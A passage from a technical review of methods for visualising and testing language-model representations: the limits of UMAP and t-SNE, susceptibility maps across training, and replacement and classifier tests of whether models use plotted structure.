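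The plots also preserved larger distances poorly. Chari and Pachter selected small groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, and UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way. *scBubbletree* reports that in a dataset of 1.3 million mouse brain cells, pairs of cells at the same distance in the plot had widely varying distances in a 20-dimensional PCA space.

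Chari and Pachter trained an autoencoder to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, to argue that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary. They measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant plot preserved both about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP plots did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion because both measures assess distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They instead measured how well the embeddings preserved neighbours and cell types, using each cell's ten nearest neighbours.

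| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | 2D PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the full data that remain neighbours in the plot | 15 to 40 percent | Below 5 percent |
| Cells whose type the neighbours in the plot predict correctly | Above 90 percent | Below 62 percent |

The cell-type labels came from clustering, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and got the same result. They make a good case that the elephant is a poor comparison, but they do not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's criticisms. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances, and recommend using them only to form hypotheses to check in the full data.

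Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full data. They suggest that noise makes distances in the full data less informative, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Both descriptions can be correct. For the impostor in the first table, one direction separates the groups perfectly, yet the distances within and between them are nearly equal. A plot can make such a difference visible, but the viewer needs the full data to see how small it is and whether it could be due to chance.

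### Neighbour count, starting layout and seed

Chari and Pachter made the same plots with 5 and with 50 neighbours. With some settings, a group of cells seemed to exist in only one of two experimental conditions, and with others it merged into a group that both conditions shared. They also tried UMAP on a continuous flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and with some neighbour counts the sheet broke into separate pieces.

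The starting layout mainly affects where clusters lie relative to one another. Points in different clusters have almost no similarity, so rearranging distant clusters barely changes the loss, and much of the starting arrangement can survive. Kobak and Linderman argued in 2021 that the starting layout is critical for preserving large-scale structure in both t-SNE and UMAP. With a random start, the clusters may move from run to run. If researchers start each checkpoint's layout from the previous checkpoint's, clusters will tend to stay in place partly for that reason, so their stable positions are weak evidence about the model.

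UMAP's layout also depends on the random seed, because the algorithm samples links and points at random. Irizarry got a different picture when he repeated his experiment, but he also drew new data, so his example does not isolate the effect of the seed.

Reusing a fitted UMAP on new data can also be misleading. Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to single-cell data and used it to place points drawn from a uniform distribution, and those points took on a structure like that of the cells. In the same way, a UMAP fitted to the last checkpoint could make activations from an early checkpoint appear to have the final clusters already. Linear PCA cannot create clusters this way.

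### How often researchers misuse the plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025, revised 2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Across all methods, 44 percent of papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method.

Jeon and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or clusters, the separation of labelled classes, or the density of a cluster. Most of the papers they reviewed used a suitable method for the first set of tasks, but a much smaller share did so for the second. t-SNE was misused the most times, while UMAP was misused in the largest share of its uses. The results were similar for papers published after two well-known guides to the methods.

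These figures count tasks for which a method is unsuitable, so they do not measure how many published conclusions are wrong. They also depend on which tasks one considers suitable. Jeon and colleagues accept t-SNE for spotting outliers because participants in an earlier user study did this well, but the fraud example shows that t-SNE can fail badly at it.

Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest one way misleading plots arise. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive plot with well-separated clusters, and four admitted doing so without understanding what the settings do.

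The review may not represent other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

### Checks for plots of activations

Neighbour overlap is a simple first check. Let $N_k(x_i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of vector $i$ in the full activation space, and $N_k(y_i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot. The overlap is

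$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}.$$

A random layout scores about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.1 percent for ten neighbours among 10,000 tokens. A useful plot can be expected to score roughly what the single-cell plots did, 15 to 40 percent. Researchers should report the overlap for each checkpoint, because a low value at one of them means the plot is less reliable there. In a pooled plot, they can also count how many of each vector's neighbours come from its own checkpoint. If this share is much higher in the plot than in the full space, the layout has exaggerated the separation between checkpoints.

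Neighbour overlap cannot detect weak clusters that t-SNE makes look strong, because an impostor dataset has exactly the same neighbours as the original. Researchers also need to measure separation in the full space, for example with the silhouette score. This score can be low even when the groups differ reliably along one direction, so comparing it across checkpoints and with a null model is more informative than using any fixed threshold. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that shows where a plot distorts distances.

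With labels such as parts of speech, researchers can also find out which step of the method lost or created a group. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, assess the similarities, or links, that t-SNE or UMAP computes between points before placing them. Their precision score is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and their recall score reflects how many of the points with that label it connects to. No layout can reliably recover a group that is missing from the links, but if the links contain the group and the plot does not, the layout step lost it. Precision tends to favour small neighbourhoods, so researchers need both scores.

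Repeating the plot with perhaps ten seeds and several neighbour counts shows how much of the plot depends on those choices. Researchers can cluster each plot and record how often two tokens fall in the same cluster, which does not depend on where the clusters lie. A difference between checkpoints is only interesting if it is larger than the differences between repeated plots of the same checkpoint. Stable clusters may still be weak, since a dataset with weak clusters can produce the same strong-looking clusters at every seed and perplexity.

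A dataset with the same covariance but no clusters tests for that. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the activation vectors, and let $v_k$ and $\lambda_k$ be their principal components and eigenvalues. Each artificial vector is

$$\tilde x_i = \mu + \sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\; z_{ik}\, v_k,$$

where the $z_{ik}$ are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Researchers then apply the same preprocessing, UMAP settings and clustering to the artificial vectors as to the real ones, and repeat this with new random numbers. If the real activations give 12 clusters and the artificial ones give between 10 and 15, the number of clusters is no evidence of structure. Each checkpoint needs its own artificial data, because its covariance differs.

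Real activations can differ from this null model for uninteresting reasons. A few very long vectors strongly affect the covariance, and the artificial data spreads that variance over all the vectors, so removing or rescaling the long ones first is better. Repeated words can also form clusters, as they may have done in GPT-2 Large. Keeping one occurrence of each token, or repeating the comparison within a single token type, would show whether any other clusters remain.

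## Susceptibility maps of small language models

One of the most detailed attempts to follow a UMAP picture through training plots susceptibilities instead of activations. Each point still represents a token in its context, but its coordinates measure how the loss on that token changes when the weights of individual components change. The maps have the same problems as activation plots. A shape recurs across checkpoints, seeds and model sizes, but part of it may come from UMAP or from how researchers estimate susceptibilities.

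### What a susceptibility measures

The measure comes from Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*. Start with a trained model with weights $w^*$ and draw many nearby weight settings $w$, favouring those with a low loss. Let $\ell_{xy}(w)$ be the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. Let $L(w)$ be the average loss over all text. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the increase in average loss, $L(w)-L(w^*)$, when only the weights in $C$ differ from the trained ones. The susceptibility of $C$ for this token is

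$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\text{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\bigr].$$

The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak external field. For a language model, the field corresponds to a slight increase in how often $y$ follows $x$ in the data. Baker and colleagues prove that the response of $\phi_C$ to this increase is the covariance times a constant.

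If the susceptibility is negative, changes to the component that hurt the model overall tend to hurt its prediction of this token even more. The component then probably helps to predict the token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. They interpret a positive susceptibility as suppression, meaning that the component hinders prediction of the token.

A positive susceptibility does not always mean that the head suppresses a token, because the formula compares each token with the average. Suppose two equally likely changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3. They raise the loss on token A by 0.2 and 0.8, and the loss on token B by 0.05 and 0.10. The susceptibility is −0.02 for A and +0.0075 for B. Yet both changes make B less probable, so the head does help to predict B, but less than it helps to predict the average token.

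Baker and colleagues drew the weight settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps that lower the loss, adds random noise to each step, and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. They ran it four times for each component, with 100 draws per run.

Each token has one susceptibility per component, and these numbers form its susceptibility vector. Unlike an activation vector, this vector depends on the token that comes next. After "the cat sat on the", a model has the same activations whether the next word is "mat" or "sofa", but the two words have different susceptibility vectors.

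### A long, thin map

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied UMAP to these vectors at several points in training. Their 3-million-parameter model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They took 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 text collections, and scaled each head's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They show maps for steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, with tokens coloured by category, such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spacing.

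All the maps are long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call the shape the "rainbow serpent". The length follows from the first principal component, which explains 98.81 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end of training. After scaling, the 16 heads have a total variance of 16. If every pair of heads had the same correlation $r$, the first component's share would be

$$\frac{1+15r}{16},$$

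so the two percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.99 and 0.95. A token with a high value for one head almost always has high values for the others.

At the end of training, the first component explains 95.19 percent of the variance and the second explains 2.62 percent, so the cloud is about $\sqrt{95.19/2.62}\approx 6.0$ times as long as it is wide. At step 900 it was at least nine times as long as it was wide. Only a long chain of UMAP's neighbour links connects the two ends of such a cloud, so the layout also tends to be long.

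Baker and colleagues had already found this component in the same model. Word endings lie towards its positive end, and word beginnings and spaces towards its negative end. The researchers interpret the component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The way they estimate susceptibilities could also make the heads look alike. With $\Delta = \ell_{xy}-L$, the estimate is

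$$\hat\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\langle \phi_C\,\Delta\rangle_{C} + \langle\phi_C\rangle_{C}\,\langle\Delta\rangle_{\text{all}},$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle_C$ is an average over draws in which only component $C$ changes, and $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is an average over draws in which all the weights change. For a given token, the last factor is the same for every head. Every head's values therefore contain a copy of one shared pattern across tokens, namely how much each token's loss rises when the whole model changes. If this pattern varies a lot between tokens, it pushes the correlations between heads towards 1. It is unclear how much of the first component comes from this. Repeating the PCA with $\langle\Delta\rangle_C$ in place of $\langle\Delta\rangle_{\text{all}}$ would show it.

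### One fit per checkpoint

Each checkpoint appears to have its own scaling and its own UMAP layout. Wang and colleagues do not state this directly, but their appendix defines the data matrix for one fixed set of weights. The maps can face different ways, so each has an arrow marking the direction of the first component. Each head's values have a standard deviation of one at every checkpoint, so the maps can't show whether susceptibilities grew during training.

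Wang and colleagues also average the susceptibilities of all tokens in a category, separately for each head, and plot the averages over training. This avoids both problems. The averages form vectors in which each coordinate corresponds to the same head throughout a run, so unlike activation vectors, they need no alignment between checkpoints. They confirm, for example, that word beginnings and word endings moved towards opposite ends of the first component between steps 900 and 9,000.

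### The widening and the induction circuit

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the map became visibly wider. Tokens that continue a repeated pattern gathered on one side and word endings on the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text.

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to every position, so the vector at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", an induction head in the second layer attends to "Lovelace" because it follows an earlier "Ada", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Earlier studies of this model had identified two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and a head that attends to the current token.

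Among the tokens that continue repeated patterns, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent between the two checkpoints. Histograms of the tokens' positions along this component show the same change. Both results come from PCA, so the widening is not just a distortion by UMAP. Most of the change in other measures of the circuit, which are based on where the heads attend and how well the model uses earlier text, also occurred in this period.

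The clearest link to the induction circuit comes from Baker and colleagues, who ran PCA on each layer separately. In both layers, the second component had positive weights for the heads in the circuit and negative weights for the rest. If all splits of eight heads into a positive and a negative group were equally likely, the chance of such a match in one layer would be 1 in 127. They found the circuit this way in all four seeds, although different heads form it in each.

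Wang and colleagues ran one PCA on both layers together, and its second component mainly contrasts the first layer with the second. The circuit's heads stand out within each layer, but the map's width only partly reflects the circuit. Repeating the analysis without the five heads would show how much of the widening depends on them.

### The spacing tokens

At step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (spaces, newlines and tabs) had separated from the rest of the map. By step 17,500 it had rejoined the map at one end, and by the end of training it formed a fin. The tokens in this group mostly follow other spacing tokens. Those farther out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of them, in one case 665 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to tell spaces apart and count them, though they cannot fully explain how it would do so.

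The group stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. They also tried values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 (1,000 neighbours with one token in eight), and dismissed anything that did not appear at every setting. Most UMAP plots are checked less thoroughly. The group is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting, but a weakly separated group could also appear at every setting.

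The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form the densest cluster of spacing tokens near one end of the cloud. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later components, which together explain only 1.6 percent of the variance, separate the fin from the rest. Alternatively, the fin may look large in UMAP because its tokens are unusually similar, since UMAP spreads out tight clusters.

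Tokens in long runs of spaces could have similar susceptibilities even if the model doesn't count the spaces. If another space is almost certain under every sampled weight setting, its loss stays near zero, and the formula gives all such tokens nearly the same susceptibility vector. Tokens farther out on the fin might then just be easier to predict. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities and losses across tokens in general, but the correlation could still be strong within this group. Colouring the fin by loss would be an easy way to test this.

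The order along the fin seems real, because average susceptibilities computed without UMAP also change with the length of the run of spaces. However, the fin may depend on the tokenizer. In this model, each space can be a separate token, while the Pythia tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces.

### How similar the four seeds are

Wang and colleagues studied four seeds of the model and describe the overall structure as strikingly similar across them. They compared the maps by eye, along with the category averages and the heads' weights in the first three principal components. They report no numerical similarity score.

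All four final maps have a fin and a similar order of token categories along their length and width, but the fin formed differently across seeds. A group of spacing tokens separated from the main body first in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. The maps use the same four checkpoints for every seed even though the training stages end at slightly different times, which could explain some of the differences.

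Linear CKA would score the similarity between two seeds' vectors for the same tokens without requiring heads to be matched. Researchers would need to remove the uniform first component before computing it, since that component would otherwise dominate the score.

### Clusters without a map

A later study, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a different model and method. The researchers computed 780,000 susceptibility vectors for the trained Pythia-14M, each with 32 components. The paper describes the components as attention heads, but some larger models have more components than heads, so the components probably include MLPs and embedding matrices. Gordon and colleagues used UMAP only for illustration and looked for clusters in the vectors themselves.

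For the clustering, each component was scaled as before, and then each token's mean over all 32 components was subtracted. The subtraction removes the part shared equally by all components, which gave the earlier maps their length. In Pythia-14M the first principal component explains 71 percent of the variance, so the clusters depend mainly on the remaining 29 percent. The published UMAP plots omit the subtraction, so their data is not quite the same as the data used for clustering.

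Gordon and colleagues then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs, and searched the resulting graph for groups with low conductance. For a set of tokens $S$, conductance is

$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\bigl(\text{vol}(S),\,\text{vol}(\bar S)\bigr)}.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of all other tokens, $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of the links between the two sets, and $\text{vol}(S)$ is the sum of the link weights of the tokens in $S$. If $S$ has 100 tokens with a link weight of 10 each, and links with a total weight of 50 lead outside $S$, its conductance is 50/1,000, or 0.05. A random set of 1,000 tokens has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

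The algorithm starts from a random token and ranks the others by how often a random walk from that token would visit them. It then cuts the ranking where the resulting group has the lowest conductance. If that group includes over 99 percent of the tokens the walk reached, the start was probably inside a large featureless region, and the algorithm excludes all of them as future starting points. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. It accepts all other groups, however high their conductance, and repeats the search until it has dealt with almost all tokens.

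This produced 510 clusters. Many separate different uses of the same token, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics, or opening and closing quotation marks. Others combine different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". These examples are good evidence that the vectors depend on context as well as on the token. The researchers themselves judged a random sample of 30 clusters and found that most had a single theme that described over 90 percent of their tokens.

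The number 510 is harder to interpret because the procedure has no upper limit on conductance, so it might also find clusters in data that has none. Running it on artificial vectors with the same covariance would give a baseline. Most clusters are narrow. Their average entropy over tokens is 1.23, which corresponds to between two and four equally common tokens.

### Why tokens might cluster

Gordon and colleagues also explain mathematically why tokens should form groups. They apply the singular value decomposition to the true probabilities of each token after each context, much as Zhao and Thrampoulidis did for a table of which words can follow which contexts. The result is a set of patterns, and every susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to pairs of these patterns:

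$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

The weight $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly context pattern $\alpha$ and token pattern $\beta$ apply to this token in this context. It depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to the two patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero.

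Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar vectors. If they differ only in a pattern the model does not respond to, their vectors are identical. During training, a group of tokens should therefore split when the model learns to distinguish its members. The equation is an algebraic identity, so finding clusters does not confirm that each one corresponds to a single pattern. Nobody can compute the patterns for real text, because this would require the true probability of every token in every context.

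### Comparison with activation features and random noise

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M's residual stream activations. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active at the cluster's tokens, compared with nearby tokens, in at least 80 percent of the examples they checked. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 percent). Most matched features were active in fewer than 5 percent of examples from other clusters.

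This suggests that susceptibilities and activations share some structure, even between two different models. But the match rate needs a baseline, because the autoencoders have 32,768 features in each of three layers, and some probably respond to a single common token. A random group of commas might therefore match a feature as well as a cluster of commas does. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same tokens would show how much the match depends on context.

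Gordon and colleagues also tested whether their results depend on the loss. They removed the steps that lower the loss but kept the random noise and the pull towards the trained weights. The first principal component's share rose from 71 to 87 percent, the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters.

The steps that lower the loss therefore seem to help separate finer groups. The uniform component does not require them, so it probably reflects something general, such as how easily a token's prediction changes under any disturbance. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because removing these steps also lets the weights move farther from the trained model. Choosing the noise so that both methods raise the average loss equally would separate the two effects.

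### From 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the Pythia-14M clusters persist in larger models. They kept the same groups of tokens, built a new neighbour graph from each larger model's susceptibilities, and recomputed the conductance. It was well below 1 for the clusters in all five models, and about 1 for random sets of tokens. This is good evidence that the clusters are not peculiar to one model. But random sets mix unrelated tokens, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Groups of identical tokens would again be a stricter one.

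When the researchers searched each larger model for its own clusters, they found fewer.

| Parameters | Clusters | Susceptibilities per token |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

It seems unlikely that larger models distinguish fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, and that distances become noisier with more components. Larger models may also respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the clusters.

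*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with large models. With standard settings, Langevin sampling in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the draws contained almost no information about the loss. Beyond local curvature, draws far from the trained weights mostly measured a trend common to all components. The paper estimated a different quantity, the local learning coefficient, so its result may not carry over to susceptibilities. Reporting how far the sampled weights move would help readers judge whether it does.

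The *Interesting examples* page of the interactive maps' companion website compares models of different sizes by eye. Sentence openings such as "The" and "These" lie near one another in the 3-million-parameter model and in several Pythia models. Multiplication signs form a clear group in models of up to 70 million parameters and a more diffuse one in larger models. The double space between multiple-choice answers forms a visible group at 160 million parameters but not at 70 million, and the page suggests that the smaller model doesn't "know" this pattern. However, the conductance method found clusters for the same double space in the even smaller Pythia-14M, so a group's absence from a map is poor evidence that the model has not learned the pattern.

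The Pythia study compares trained models of different sizes, so it does not show when the clusters form during training. Tracking the 510 groups through Pythia-14M's public checkpoints would show this, and their conductance could be compared across checkpoints without aligning any maps. The same analysis would be expensive for larger models. Baker and colleagues put the cost of computing susceptibilities for all attention heads at about $2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so twenty checkpoints of the larger model would cost around $100,000.

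In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet propose using susceptibilities in reverse, to work out which changes to the training data should produce a desired change in a model's internal structure.

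## Tests of whether the model uses the plotted structure

A pattern can appear at every checkpoint and in every seed and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Pythia and OLMo-2 models, for instance, answered science questions about equally well without their highest-variance directions. To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change or remove it in the activation vectors, run the rest of the network, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

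### Simplified models that fail on new data

If a few principal components or clusters capture what part of a model does, the model should behave the same when that part is reduced to them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The training data contained 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head per layer, and represented each token with 32 numbers.

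Some test strings had the same sequence of opening and closing as a training string, but with different bracket types. Others had a new sequence, or had brackets nested more than 10 levels deep. The trained models were perfect on familiar sequences, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75 percent accurate on deeper strings.

The models seem to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer. The second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The head in this layer computes query and key vectors from the residual stream, and their dot products determine where it attends. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. They either fitted a singular value decomposition to 1,000 training strings and kept only the first few directions, or ran k-means and replaced every vector with the nearest cluster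 centre.

With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100 percent of the time on familiar sequences. On new sequences, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Clustering produced a similar gap. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

One of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones, which may explain part of the gap. After `([{}`, the current depth is 2, and the only opening bracket at an even depth is `[`, the right one to close. After `([{<>}`, the depth is again 2, but the most recent opening bracket at an even depth is `<` at depth 4, which is already closed, so a head that distinguishes only odd from even depths would pick the wrong bracket. When the real models made mistakes, they often attended to a bracket two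 levels too high or too low, as this explanation predicts.

String length could also contribute, since the familiar test strings were at most 30 tokens long, so Friedman and colleagues split the new sequences into those of up to 32 tokens and longer ones. They report consistent gaps on the new data.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Forcing the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position made the model perform slightly better than the original on deeper strings. This change isn't fitted to data, so a poor choice of fitting data can't explain the mismatch.

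The researchers repeated the test with larger transformers, which had four layers of four heads each and were trained on Java functions to predict the next character. For each head separately, they reduced the queries and keys from 64 dimensions to a smaller number. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which appears to be an induction head, to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages.

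Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to fit the projection may lack the cases where the missing directions matter, or it may contain those cases but have too little variance along those directions. Fitting on more varied data would help only if those cases are missing. Either way, a projection fitted to ordinary text can look complete and still omit something the model needs for unusual text.

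The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on familiar bracket sequences earlier in training than on new ones. Simplifying the model at several checkpoints could show whether the directions missing from the four-dimensional version form between those two points.

### Which components are enough at each checkpoint

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, later applied replacement tests to successive checkpoints of seven pretrained language models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that predict masked words instead of the next one. They recorded MLP outputs, not the residual stream, at six layers and eight checkpoints per model.

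They wrote each output vector approximately as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i u_i v_i,$$

where the directions $v_i$ are the same for all inputs, the amounts $u_i$ depend on the input, and $b$ is a constant. There were about half as many directions as dimensions. They used four methods to find them:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD), without centring, gives perpendicular directions in order of strength.
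- Independent component analysis looks for amounts that are statistically independent of each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation shifts the data so that it has no negative values and allows only non-negative amounts and directions.
- Semi-non-negative factorisation requires non-negative amounts but lets the directions have either sign.

Next, they gave each component a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaced the vector with $b + \sum_i z_i u_i v_i$. They chose the weights to minimise a loss plus a small penalty on $\sum_i z_i$, so a component kept its weight only if it lowered the loss enough to offset the penalty. They fitted the directions on up to 8,000 passages, chose the weights on 4,000 others, and measured the effect on one prediction in each of 3,000 more. The table gives medians across the seven models.

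| What the weights had to preserve | Weight kept (percent of maximum) | Squared error (percent of variance) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors themselves | 73.0 | 21.5 | 0.37 |
| The predictions of a trained linear map into the model's output head | 83.4 | 27.0 | 0.47 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6 | 95.9 | 0.80 |

Replacing every vector with the mean would give a squared error of 100 percent. The weights in the last row give an error almost as high, yet the models lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the variance in an MLP's output therefore seems unnecessary for these predictions.

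How surprising this is depends on how much accuracy the models would lose if that MLP's output were removed. The residual stream still carries the output of every other part of the model, so a single MLP may matter little. In OLMo-1B, the median weight kept was only 0.6 percent, and in 21 percent of cases no component kept more than half its weight, so nearly all of the output may be dispensable in some layers. Replacing each MLP's output with its mean would provide the missing baseline.

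### Were the high-variance directions the useful ones?

For small changes, the effect of an error $\Delta$ in the vector on the predictions is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta^{\top} G\, \Delta\bigr],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move and $G$ measures how strongly they respond to each direction. Suppose one direction has a squared error of 100 and a response of 0.001, and another has a squared error of 1 and a response of 1. The larger error costs 0.05 and the smaller one 0.5. Explained variance ignores $G$, so it can't distinguish these cases.

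Even so, Bernas and colleagues found that components with high energy usually had high sensitivity too. A component's energy is the average squared length of its contribution, and its sensitivity is the average squared rate at which the loss changes as the component is scaled. The median rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the models. Picking the same number of components by energy alone would have captured slightly more of the total sensitivity than the fitted weights did.

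Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. If one component's contributions are ten times as long as another's, and the loss responds equally to a step of fixed length along either, the longer component scores 100 times higher on sensitivity. Energy also differs from variance because it measures distance from the origin, so a component with a large constant value has high energy and no variance. Such a component could matter to the model but be invisible in a centred PCA plot, which would help explain how the weights in the last row preserve the predictions while keeping so little of the variance.

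The strongest components were more likely to be useful than the weak ones, but a direction's large share of the variance was poor evidence that the model depended on it.

The results provide less evidence about when components become sufficient. In the Pythia models, the weight needed to preserve predictions rose by 25 to 32 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints, and the replacement did more damage at later checkpoints. In EuroBERT-210M, the damage declined. Bernas and colleagues did not set a threshold for sufficiency or follow individual components, and they caution against reading their curves as onset times. Their first checkpoint was at step 1,000 in the two smaller Pythia models and step 10,000 in the largest, after much of the early reorganisation. They also used the same five text sources for fitting and testing, so their held-out test would not detect the kind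 of gap Friedman and colleagues found.

### How many components a sentiment classifier needs

Another way to study usefulness is to train a classifier on different numbers of principal components. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal Representation Size*, using Pythia-70M at ten checkpoints between steps 2 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, they fitted PCA to activations from general text and recorded the final layer's 512-number vector at the last token of each labelled sentence. They then trained linear classifiers to tell positive sentences from negative ones, using 14 component counts from 2 to 512, training sets of 100 to 67,349 sentences, and six seeds.

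The best number of components depended on the amount of labelled data. With the full set, accuracy rose steadily with the number of components. With 2,000 labelled sentences, an intermediate number worked best, and later checkpoints benefited from keeping fewer. With only 100 sentences, the best number was high again and varied more from run to run.

Their theory, for linear regression on principal components, explains why the number of labels matters. With $m$ components and $n$ labelled examples, where $n$ is larger than $m$, noise in the labels adds an error proportional to

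$$\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

For 2,000 examples, this is 0.34 with all 512 components and 0.05 with the first 100. For 67,349 examples, it is below 0.01 even with all 512. Dropping components can therefore reduce the error when labels are scarce, even if some of the dropped components carry useful information.

The best number also depends on the task and the labels. Averaged over checkpoints and training-set sizes, it was about 327 for sentiment, 432 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 14 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When Njaradi and colleagues redrew 80 percent of the sentiment training labels at random, the best number for sentiment fell from 327 to 154, although the model's activations were the same. Because ties went to the smaller count, a low number can mean either strong compression or that no count works well.

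Njaradi and colleagues report that tuning the number of principal components always gave accuracy at least as high as using the full vectors. This is almost guaranteed, because all 512 components were among the options. They chose the best number on the same 872 sentences they used to report accuracy. At 80 percent accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to change which number scores highest when several perform similarly. They also fitted PCA to fewer passages at steps 2, 8 and 32 than at later checkpoints, so comparisons between these early steps and later ones reflect changes in the fit as well as in the model.

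A classifier's success shows that the activations contain the sentiment label, but not that the model uses it. The belief-state regressions had the same limitation, even with their shuffled and held-out controls. Early in training, a classifier could already read subject–verb agreement information that Pythia-6.9B did not yet use. To test this for sentiment, researchers could remove the classifier's direction from the activations and check whether the model still continues positive and negative reviews differently.

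### One dictionary for several checkpoints

To learn when a model starts using a structure, researchers also need to identify that structure at different checkpoints. PCA directions are hard to match across checkpoints because their order can change and directions with similar variance can mix. Sparse autoencoders give more specific directions, called features, but feature numbers don't correspond between separately trained autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can even learn different features.

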